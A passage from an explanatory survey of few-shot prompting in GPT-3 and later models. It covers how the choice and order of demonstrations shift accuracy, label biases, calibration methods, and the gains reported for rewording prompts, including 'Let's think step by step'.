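With the 2.7B model, going from no demonstrations to one lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. On DBPedia, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the model often repeating the label of its only demonstration. (Their text lists SST-2 among the four tasks, but their table shows SST-2 rising by ten points and CB falling instead.) Even with eight demonstrations, the model did slightly worse on SST-2, TREC and CB than with none.

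The first demonstration helped the 175B model on every task, and on DBPedia it raised accuracy from 22.0% to 79.3%. Adding more sometimes lowered accuracy. On TREC, it fell from 60.2% with four demonstrations to 45.6% with eight, a difference of almost four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall on CB from 50.9% to 45.2% could easily be chance, given how much accuracy varied between prompts.

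The standard deviation rose between one and four examples in ten of the twelve rows, and fell between four and eight, also in ten. In nine rows it was highest at four, the number used in most of the well-known experiments on prompt sensitivity. A user with eight examples could therefore expect somewhat steadier results than those experiments suggest. Part of the improvement is misleading, though, because the 2.7B model's smaller spread on SST-2 came with an accuracy of 54.0%, close to guessing.

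Accuracy still varied with eight demonstrations, and Zhao and colleagues found a large spread even with 16 on the three datasets where they tried that many. Lu and colleagues tested larger numbers of demonstrations only on GPT-2. Average accuracy rose, but the spread between orders remained large and sometimes increased.

Accuracy on some tasks did become stable with more demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues tested a model they label 13B on copying the director's name from a question about a film. Its accuracy averaged 58.6% with one demonstration (standard deviation 21.4) and 77.8% with eight (standard deviation 0.5).

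### Which tasks and models were fragile

Lu and colleagues tested more model sizes than Zhao and colleagues did, giving each model four demonstrations on the following tasks. Always choosing the most common label would score between 50% and 52% on each task.

| Model | SST-2 | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 58.9 (7.8) | 52.1 (0.7) | 50.1 (1.0) |
| GPT-2 0.3B | 61.0 (13.2) | 54.4 (7.9) | 50.2 (5.3) |
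| GPT-2 0.8B | 74.5 (10.3) | 56.4 (9.1) | 38.8 (8.5) |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 66.8 (10.8) | 59.7 (10.4) | 53.8 (4.7) |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 78.0 (10.7) | 49.1 (2.9) | 50.4 (0.7) |
| GPT-3 175B | 93.9 (0.6) | 71.2 (7.3) | 75.1 (5.1) |

A model can have a small standard deviation and still be unreliable. The 2.7B model's was only 0.7 on CB because it did no better than guessing with any prompt. On tasks the small models could do, such as SST-2, their accuracy varied by around ten points. For comparison, Lu and colleagues note that repeated fine-tuning runs on a full dataset typically differ by less than one point.

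The 175B model was very stable on SST-2 and two similar sets of film and product reviews, but much less stable on Subj and CB. Size therefore helped a great deal with judging whether a review is favourable, but less with other kinds of classification.

The results for the 175B model come from only two sets of demonstrations, each tested in twelve orders, because more would have cost too much. If one set in five is bad, as in the SST-2 example from Liu and colleagues, two random sets will both be good 64% of the time. This could explain why the standard deviation on SST-2 is 0.6 in these results but 3.3 in those from Zhao and colleagues, who used five sets and did not balance the labels.

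The averages also differ between the two groups. With four demonstrations, the 2.7B model averaged 59.1% on SST-2 in Zhao and colleagues' tests and 78.0% in Lu and colleagues' tests, although both groups used the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:". On CB, the 175B model averaged 45.2% and 75.1% respectively, but the two groups worded their prompts differently. The balance of labels may explain part of the gap. Neither group's average should be taken as GPT-3's accuracy on the task.

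*Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) tested Ada and Babbage with five random sets of demonstrations. Accuracy varied considerably on AGNews and TREC but much less on SST-2, which is hard to reconcile with both earlier results. If the "2.7B" model was in fact Ada or Babbage, sentiment classification was sensitive to the prompt in two experiments and fairly stable in a third. The general finding that small models are sensitive to their prompts is better supported than any ranking of the tasks by sensitivity.

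The largest GPT-3's performance could also vary widely with the demonstrations when it had to write an answer. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) tested it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with a passage to consult in each prompt. Its F1 scores with three different sets of demonstrations were 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636. Order seems to have mattered little in an experiment by Liu and colleagues on the same questions without the passage. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with 64 demonstrations similar to each question, and five orders scored between 41.6% and 42.8%, a difference small enough to be chance on about 3,600 questions.

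## Why the answers shift, and how calibration corrects them

A prompt can score 50% on a balanced set of film reviews even when the model tells positive reviews from negative ones fairly well. This happens if the model gives nearly every review the same label, and Lu and colleagues found that most of the example orders that failed produced such lopsided predictions. Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to three biases and proposed a correction, contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples beyond those in the prompt.

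### Three biases

Majority label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common answer in the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues put more positive than negative reviews in a four-shot prompt, the 2.7B model labelled most of a balanced validation set Positive. The model also repeated answers too often when it had to produce a fact. With four facts from LAMA in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers given there, although the correct answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time. At least a quarter of all its answers were therefore wrong and copied from the prompt.

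Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt. With two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model mostly predicted Negative. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were Negative, so the last label outweighed the majority. (Zhao and colleagues print this prompt as "P P N" but describe three quarters of its examples as positive, so it must have had four examples.) On LAMA, the model repeated the first and second answers each about 8 points more often than it should have, the third 14.3 points and the fourth 16.1 points. These excesses add up to more than the overall excess, probably because two demonstrations can share an answer, so one repeat counts twice.

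Common token bias comes from the training data rather than the prompt. DBPedia has 14 topics of equal size, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". With no demonstrations in the prompt, there was a correlation of 0.67 between how often GPT-3 chose a topic and how common the topic's name is on the web. With only 14 names, the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.9, so frequency seems to matter but may not be the main cause.

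These biases correspond to the three parts of the prompt that affect accuracy. Choosing different demonstrations changes the balance of labels, reordering them changes which label comes last, and a new format can introduce new label words.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested an extreme case of majority label bias in six newer models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Replacing the last demonstration with a correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but putting the same dog first had no effect. The test contained only dogs, which makes the failure look worse than it would on an ordinary test, where always answering "cat" would score 50%. Such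 prompts also rarely occur by chance, since eight random demonstrations from two equally common classes all have the same label about once in 128 draws.

Balancing the labels removes the majority bias but not the recency bias, as the prompt with two positive and two negative reviews shows. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that balancing can even worsen position bias on multiple-choice questions, when each option letter is used equally often in the demonstrations and the model has fewer than a trillion parameters.

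### Where recency comes from

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so the evidence about mechanisms comes from other models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on a task with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They switched off individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and measured how the answer changed.

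In Qwen3-4B, about ninety attention heads attend to demonstrations of the same class as the test input and copy their labels. These heads give more weight to late demonstrations. Other things being equal, the last one gets roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the first. Another two dozen heads lower the score of whichever label came last, which cancels this preference. When Gao and Gao switched off this second group, the model began to favour the last label, but its average margin for the correct answer also nearly tripled, so the heads that cancel the preference apparently also weaken the model's answers.

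The cancellation works only on average. Reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts it changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. The correct label was typically only about twice as likely as the other, so a new order could easily change the answer. Weaker opposing heads in GPT-3 would explain its recency bias, but nobody has been able to check whether it has them.

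It is less clear why late positions get more weight. One explanation is the training data, since the next word in ordinary text usually depends most on the words just before it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) supports this, finding that recency effects match how much training requires short-term retrieval. It attributes the opposite preference, for early items, largely to the models' left-to-right design.

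Theorists have looked for the cause in the architecture. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), early tokens gain influence because every later token can draw on them, layer after layer. Relative positional encodings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, counter this effect by favouring nearby tokens. GPT-3 instead learns a separate vector for each position, so relative encodings can't be the source of its recency bias. The theory is also incomplete for large models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that an analysis based on attention alone predicts a collapse onto the first token, which large models do not show.

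Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, separated the effect of position from that of meaning by averaging predictions over hundreds of random reorderings of the text. Each of the seven models tested, including three that are not transformers, had its own pattern of favouring early or late items. A strong preference for the last label is therefore probably learned in training rather than inherent in every language model.

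### A shifted cut-off

Together, the three biases often simply shift the model's probabilities toward one answer. For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues plotted the probability of "Positive" for 25 reviews, and it was high even for many of the negative ones. The usual cut-off of 0.5 therefore labelled too many reviews positive, but raising it to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy on the validation set with the same prompt.

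The model could therefore tell the reviews apart, and only its cut-off was wrong. But finding the right cut-off, 0.68, takes more labelled reviews than someone with four examples has. Contextual calibration estimates it without those extra reviews.

### Contextual calibration

Calibration starts by giving the model an input with no content. Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" in place of the test review in the two-shot prompt with "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film." An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Since "N/A" contains no information about a film, the extra 11.8 points must come from the prompt and the label words.

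To correct for this, they start from a general way of adjusting probabilities,

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\hat{\mathbf{p}} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ contains the label-word probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Normally, one would fit the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}$ to labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead set

$$\mathbf{W} = \mathrm{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\mathrm{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0},$$

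where $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\mathrm{cf}}$ contains the probabilities for the content-free input. This divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". The softmax function turns the results back into probabilities but keeps their order, so the prediction is simply the label with the largest ratio.

Suppose a review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative". The ratios are

$$\text{Positive: } \frac{0.60}{0.618} = 0.971, \qquad \text{Negative: } \frac{0.40}{0.382} = 1.047,$$

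and the prediction changes to Negative. The review looked favourable, but less so than no review at all.

With two classes, this is exactly a new cut-off. If $p$ is the probability of "Positive" for the review and $\pi$ the probability for "N/A", then

$$\frac{p}{\pi} > \frac{1-p}{1-\pi} \iff p > \pi,$$

so the cut-off moves from 0.5 to 0.618. The procedure doesn't make the probabilities themselves trustworthy, which is what "calibration" means in most of statistics and in work such as Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*.

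One could subtract the "N/A" probabilities instead of dividing by them. With two classes this gives the same cut-off, but with more classes the results can differ. For example, three labels might get probabilities of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07 for a test input and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for "N/A". Division gives 0.92, 1.09 and 1.40, so the third label wins. Subtraction gives −0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the second label wins.

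Division gives rare labels a large boost. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found that division worked better for classification but subtraction worked better for free text. For free text, they correct only the first token, which is chosen from about 50,000 tokens, most with tiny probabilities.

### How much accuracy it adds

The table gives average four-shot accuracy in percent before and after calibration, with standard deviations over five random sets of demonstrations in parentheses.

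| Dataset | 2.7B before | 2.7B after | 175B before | 175B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| TREC | 25.8 (11.5) | 38.6 (13.2) | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
| CB | 43.5 (11.9) | 54.2 (4.7) | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| RTE | 44.0 (1.4) | 54.5 (4.7) | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) |
| SST-2 | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
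| DBPedia | 61.0 (12.8) | 66.0 (7.5) | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) |

Across all six datasets, with zero, one, four and eight demonstrations, calibration raised accuracy in 43 of 48 comparisons. The average gain was about 13 points for the 2.7B model and 10 points for the 175B model. Zhao and colleagues claim gains of up to 30.0 points, but their table has larger ones. On DBPedia with no demonstrations, for example, the 175B model's accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%.

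Calibration did not always help. With eight demonstrations, the 175B model already scored 95.6% on SST-2, which left little room for improvement, and calibration lowered its score to 95.3%. On RTE, the model gained almost nothing at any number of demonstrations, even though its accuracy was only around 60%, so a badly placed cut-off was probably not its main problem there. The largest loss in the 48 comparisons was 0.8 points.

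Calibration also made the 175B model's four-shot accuracy steadier on every dataset. If the standard deviations are roughly right, it removed nearly all of the variance on AGNews and about half on RTE. For the 2.7B model, calibration reduced the spread on only three of the six datasets.

Calibration mostly fixed the 2.7B model's drop in accuracy between no demonstrations and one. Accuracy on DBPedia now rose with the first demonstration, and the remaining falls on AGNews and TREC were small enough to be due to chance. On CB, however, accuracy still fell by 17 points.

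Zhao and colleagues tested the "N/A" estimate against an oracle that uses the validation labels to find the best possible diagonal $\mathbf{W}$, and the two were close. But they ran this comparison only on AGNews with the 175B model, where calibration works unusually well, and they had also chosen their content-free inputs on AGNews.

In its main experiments, "Calibrate Before Use" averages the probabilities for three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string, and the placeholder that BERT uses for a hidden word. It uses this combination on every dataset because it gave the best accuracy on AGNews. That choice relied on extra labels, which the method is meant to do without, but this probably had little effect on the results. On AGNews with no demonstrations, the combination scored 66.5%, only one point more than the next-best input tried, a string of random characters. The choice could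 not have directly inflated the scores on the other datasets.

The choice of content-free input still affects accuracy. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, and 79.4% with "the man." All nine inputs that Zhao and colleagues tried beat no calibration on both datasets, but a user cannot tell from these two phrases alone which one will work better.

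### What a new cut-off cannot fix

When Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to the largest GPT-2 with two demonstrations, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely with the order of the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues reported similar results for the same model. With four demonstrations on SST-2, calibration raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 73.8%, but the standard deviation between sets of demonstrations also rose, from 8.4 to 10.9.

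There are two possible reasons. "N/A" may give a poor estimate of the right cut-off for some orders, or the order may change how well the model separates the classes. If good reviews score between 0.70 and 0.90 and bad ones between 0.40 and 0.65, a cut-off of 0.68 sorts them perfectly. If both kinds are scattered between 0.50 and 0.80, no cut-off will separate them well. Finding the best cut-off for each order and measuring how much variation remains would help tell the two reasons apart, but Lu and colleagues did not report such a test.

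Contextual calibration also fails to repair the most extreme prompts. In Liu's experiments with eight identical labels, it solved the problem on an arithmetic task but left a 40-point gap on the cat and dog task. Liu argues that the models compute the right answer and then overwrite it. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, predictions read from the middle layers were right almost 100% of the time, while the final output was always wrong. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the correct answer was always "dog", since middle layers that lean towards "dog" would give the same result. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell from almost 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, which makes such a lean more plausible.

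### Better estimates of the bias

If "N/A" is a poor stand-in for a real input, a better one should help. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a bias that comes from the task's vocabulary, which "N/A" therefore misses. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on labelling tweets "hate" or "neutral". The model favoured neither label when the input was random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the words were drawn at random from the tweets. The two classes are nearly equal in size, so 0.95 is not a sensible guess for an unknown tweet.

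"Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning" uses the term domain-label bias for the way a task's vocabulary can push a model toward certain labels. Its correction, domain-context calibration, draws random words from the task's unlabelled texts, strings them together to the length of an average input, and gets the label probabilities for the result. It repeats this 20 times, then divides the label probabilities for a real input by the average instead of by the probabilities for "N/A". The random strings have the task's vocabulary but almost no meaning.

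On three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, GPT-3 averaged an F1 of 47.4 with eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration raised this to 49.8 and domain-context calibration to 61.8. With no demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered GPT-3's score from 51.5 to 36.2, while domain-context calibration raised it to 61.4. Fei and colleagues also found that "N/A" is not neutral on sentiment tasks. Using it to calibrate GPT-J pushed predictions towards the positive class, and even one random English word worked better on average.

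"N/A" has another weakness on tasks that compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, where the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. A content-free prompt uses "N/A" for both, and because the two match, the model is biased towards the label that says one follows from the other. Dividing by this result penalises that label even when it is correct. With one demonstration per class, contextual calibration lowered the QNLI accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. The same effect may explain why calibration lowered GPT-2's accuracy on CB from 44.6% to 17.9% when Zhao and colleagues used no demonstrations.

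Random words did not solve this either, and domain-context calibration got only 65.6% on QNLI. Zhou and colleagues therefore use real inputs. Their batch calibration runs the model on a batch of unlabelled test inputs, averages the scores for each label, and corrects every prediction by that average. About ten inputs are enough for good results. Over 13 tasks, the averages in percent were:

| Model | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
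|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

Most of these tasks involve two texts, which makes "N/A" a less suitable input for contextual calibration. On SST-2, which uses single sentences, PaLM 2-S scored 95.5% with contextual calibration and 95.4% with batch calibration.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes all three methods as the same division,

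$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\hat{P}(y \mid C)},$$

where $x$ is the test input, $C$ is the rest of the prompt, and $\hat{P}(y \mid C)$ is an estimate of how likely the model is to choose label $y$ before it reads the input. They differ only in how they get this estimate.

| Method | Source of the estimate | What it adds to the repair | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | "N/A" or similar | Corrects for the demonstrations and label words | None |
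| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | Also corrects for the task's vocabulary | Unlabelled texts |
| Batch calibration | Real test inputs | Also avoids misleading artificial inputs | A batch of unlabelled inputs |

Batch calibration can overcorrect when the classes are uneven. Suppose 90% of the reviews in a batch are good and the model gives them an average probability of 0.90 for "Positive", while the rest are bad and average 0.10. The batch average is 0.82, and dividing by it makes 0.82 the cut-off. A mildly favourable review at 0.75 would count as negative, even though the model had no bias to correct. This may partly explain why batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's scores by about three points on each of two paraphrase datasets with uneven classes, MRPC and QQP.

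Zhou and colleagues also tried fitting the strength of the correction on a 128-shot labelled set. This added only about one point on average, and the extra labels mean this version is not strictly few-shot. The ordinary version needs no extra labels, but it does need other test inputs, which someone with a single question does not have.

All of these methods work best with a fixed list of labels. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that free-form output has no such list to calibrate over. Zhao and colleagues instead treated every possible first token as a label. This helped on some tasks when the prompt had one demonstration, but with eight demonstrations it made almost no difference on LAMA or on extracting details about films.

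### When synonyms take the probability

A right answer can also score below a wrong one because the model favors a different wording of it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model may well assign a high probability to baths in general, but it will put most of that probability on "bathtub", which is not an option. "Puddle" can then score higher than "whirlpool bath" even though the model assigns baths a higher total probability.

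Their correction is close to the division that the GPT-3 team used on three datasets, but it replaces the bare "Answer:" with a generic text suited to each task, such as "because" for questions about causes. With no demonstrations, the correction raised the 175B model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, and on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. On ARC's easy questions it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. It also did badly on HellaSwag, where the wrong endings are often strange, because the division removes the useful evidence that a strange ending has a low probability.

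Holtzman and colleagues report higher accuracy than contextual calibration in nine of ten comparisons, but they took the calibration scores from Zhao and colleagues, who used different prompts. On AGNews, Holtzman and colleagues' advantage came entirely from their prompt. Before any correction, the 2.7B model scored 69.0% with that prompt and only 44.7% with Zhao and colleagues' prompt. Holtzman and colleagues' division lowered the first score slightly, to 67.9%, while contextual calibration raised the second to 63.2%.

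Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition between wordings caused the errors. One COPA question is whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed the sentences and compared the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The model then scores the same words both times, so different wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer about 50 times less likely in the original version but had almost no effect in the reversed one.

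If competition had been lowering the models' accuracy, plain probability should do better on the reversed questions than on the originals. It did so for only four of the eight model sizes. For the 175B model, accuracy fell from 85.2% on the original questions to 83.6% on the reversed ones, while using the division on the original questions gave 89.2%. The division clearly helps on COPA, but this experiment does not show that it helps by removing competition.

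Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" gets 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would bring "puddle" to only 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win.

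This suggests a simpler remedy: listing the options in the prompt and including a demonstration or two. With two demonstrations, competition could then have affected at most 5% of predictions in models trained to follow instructions. Dividing by a generic probability generally lowered accuracy in models that benefited from seeing the options. But listing the options can hurt models trained only to predict the next token. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that in Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, it greatly increased the probability on the listed answers but lowered accuracy.

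## What better wording and better examples were reported to gain

Calibration corrects the model's scores without changing the prompt. Other researchers rewrote the prompt or chose its demonstrations more carefully, and some reported far larger gains than calibration's average of 10 to 13 points. They used very different amounts of labelled data, up to 1.28 million images in one case.

### Translating without demonstrations

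Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested French-to-English translation on the GPT-3 models Babbage and Curie. Their simplest prompt contains only the names of the languages and the sentence to translate:

```
French: [French sentence]
English:
```

Another prompt, which they call "Master Translator", describes a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English". The prompt ends where the translation should begin. They compared both prompts with the format from the GPT-3 paper. The scores are in BLEU.

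| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-3 paper's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:", "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:", "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:", "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master Translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the two-line prompt with no demonstrations scored 5.4 points higher than the GPT-3 paper's format with ten. Adding ten demonstrations to the two-line prompt made almost no difference, and adding one lowered the score by 5.7 points. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the output that the model was treating the single example as an earlier part of the same story, so the example's meaning carried over into the translation.

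The comparison somewhat favors the new prompts, because Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce the original few-shot scores. They assumed that Curie was the 13-billion-parameter model, for which Brown and colleagues reported 31.4 with one demonstration and 38.3 with 64. EleutherAI's tests suggest that Curie was closer to the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 31.6 and 36.4. The two-line prompt therefore beat the published one-shot scores of both models but fell 3 to 5 points short of their 64-shot scores.

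In describing the experiment, Reynolds and McDonell do not say how they arrived at the two prompts or whether they used labelled data to choose them. Picking the better of the two by its test score would have made little difference on Curie, where both got about 33. A bigger limitation is that they measured only one language direction, which they attribute to limited time and money.

### Locating a task or learning it

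Reynolds and McDonell argue that GPT-3 must already have learned the vocabulary and grammar of both languages, and that the demonstrations mostly indicate which of its learned tasks the user wants. They call this task location. If they are right, a prompt that indicates the task equally well without demonstrations should score about the same, as the two-line prompt did on Curie.

A simple model makes the distinction clearer. Suppose a prompt leaves some doubt about which task $t$ the text is an instance of. The probability of answer $y$ to input $x$ is then

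$$p(y \mid x, \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(t \mid \text{prompt})\, p(y \mid x, t).$$

A prompt can help by locating the task, which raises $p(t \mid \text{prompt})$ for the right task $t$, or by teaching it, which improves $p(y \mid x, t)$, the quality of the answers once the task is clear. For example, a model might translate French correctly 90% of the time when it translates at all, but have a 40% chance of continuing the French text instead after a vague prompt. Its accuracy would be 54%. A clearer prompt that cut this chance to 5% would raise accuracy to 85.5% without improving the model's French.

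Translation is an easy case for this theory, since even Brown and colleagues attributed that ability to training. A good zero-shot score shows only that a model can do a task without demonstrations, but the model might still learn from them when they are provided.

Task location suggests a way to write prompts. GPT-3 learned to continue text by all kinds of writers, including bad translators, so Reynolds and McDonell recommend prompts that make unwanted continuations unlikely as well as making the wanted one likely. For example, a clumsy translation is unlikely to follow a sentence that describes the translator as masterful. Their "Master Translator" prompt scored 3 points higher than the two-line prompt on Babbage but did not help on Curie.

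### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got much larger gains by adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", after each question. They mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The model first wrote out some reasoning. They then added this reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the prompt, and ran the model again to get the answer.

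On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, improved from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

The sentence also worked better than ordinary demonstrations. With eight demonstrations that gave only the answers, text-davinci-002 scored 33.8% on MultiArith and 15.6% on GSM8K. Eight demonstrations that included the reasoning raised the scores to 93.0% and 48.7%.

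Since "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic, the model must have learned the arithmetic in training. That fits the idea of task location, but the prompt also changes how the model reaches its answer. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step, so it can work out an intermediate result before using it. Small models gained little from this, probably because they made too many mistakes in the steps.

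Some of the other reported gains depend on how the experimenters asked for the final answer. Kojima and colleagues tested prompts with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step", and by default they used a closing phrase suited to the type of answer in both cases. They then repeated the tests with "The answer is" as the closing phrase. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with "Let's think step by step".

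| Dataset | Task | Tailored closing phrase | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7 → 78.7 | 22.7 → 79.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 10.4 → 40.7 | 12.5 → 40.5 |
| Date Understanding | Work out a date | 49.3 → 67.5 | 33.6 → 61.8 |
| Coin Flip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 12.8 → 91.4 | 53.8 → 87.8 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions needing several facts | 12.7 → 54.8 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
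| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice common sense | 68.8 → 64.6 | 72.6 → 64.0 |

The arithmetic gains are almost the same with either closing phrase. On StrategyQA, however, changing the phrase turns a 42-point gain into a two-point loss. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a baseline of 12.7% probably means the model often failed to give a readable "yes" or "no". More than half of the 79-point gain on Coin Flip also disappears, apparently for the same reason.

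Reasoning lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA with both phrases. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, with "child's room" and "house" among the options. The model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room, which is in a house, and so answered "house". Without the reasoning, it correctly chose "child's room".

Kojima and colleagues also tried 16 different sentences on MultiArith, including some meant to mislead the model and some that had nothing to do with the problem. These are twelve of the results:

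| Text added after the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7 |
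| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 13.1 |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | 9.3 |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored at least 45.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular phrase. The exact wording still mattered a lot, since shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered the score by 21 points. Reynolds and McDonell had already suggested the phrase about splitting the problem into steps, but hadn't measured its effect on a benchmark.

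"Let's think step by step" scored best of the nine phrases on MultiArith. Its headline score comes from the same dataset, so choosing it there could have inflated the score slightly, but the next-best phrase was only 1.4 points behind, and the total gain was 61 points. The same phrase also worked on GSM8K and with PaLM, without a new search for each task.

### Random labels and misleading instructions

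If demonstrations mostly help the model identify the task, they might still work when their labels are wrong. Min and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by replacing the labels in the prompt with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks for the models tested, which included GPT-3. This suggests that the demonstrations helped mainly by showing what the inputs and answers look like.

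Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, in prompts for two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9% on AQUA-RAT, which is also multiple-choice, and from 17.7% to 27.0% on MultiArith, where the answer is a number. They concluded that the borrowed examples helped more when the answer format matched.

But the two gains are nearly equal, at 9.5 and 9.3 points. They differ only relative to the gains from examples of the right task. Those examples raised accuracy to 39.0% on AQUA-RAT and 88.2% on MultiArith, and the borrowed examples achieved 57% of that improvement on AQUA-RAT and 13% on MultiArith. A shared format could explain the larger share on AQUA-RAT, but the two sets of problems also differ in difficulty and in how much written reasoning helps.

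Labels matter in other experiments. Majority label bias is one sign of this, and random labels would partly hide it because they tend to be balanced. Newer models can also learn a new meaning for a label. In Gao and Gao's experiments with invented labels, the demonstrations were a model's only source of information about which class each label stood for. "Positive" and "Negative" already provide most of what a model needs to classify reviews, so Min and colleagues' result is most plausible for familiar tasks with meaningful label words.

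In 2021, Webson and Pavlick found that models often learned a task just as quickly with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones. When Kojima and colleagues applied Webson and Pavlick's categories to the 16 sentences tested on MultiArith, however, the misleading and irrelevant sentences all scored below 19%, while those that encouraged reasoning scored between 46% and 79%.

The two findings may be compatible, because most of Webson and Pavlick's models also had labelled examples to learn from. A model with enough examples can work out the task despite a bad instruction. In the MultiArith test, the model had no examples, and the added sentence was also the start of its answer. When that sentence included the request to "reach an incorrect answer", accuracy was 18.7%, whereas a model that responded only to the words "step by step" should have scored close to 79%. The model may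 even have been following the instruction to answer incorrectly.

### Similar examples from a large training set

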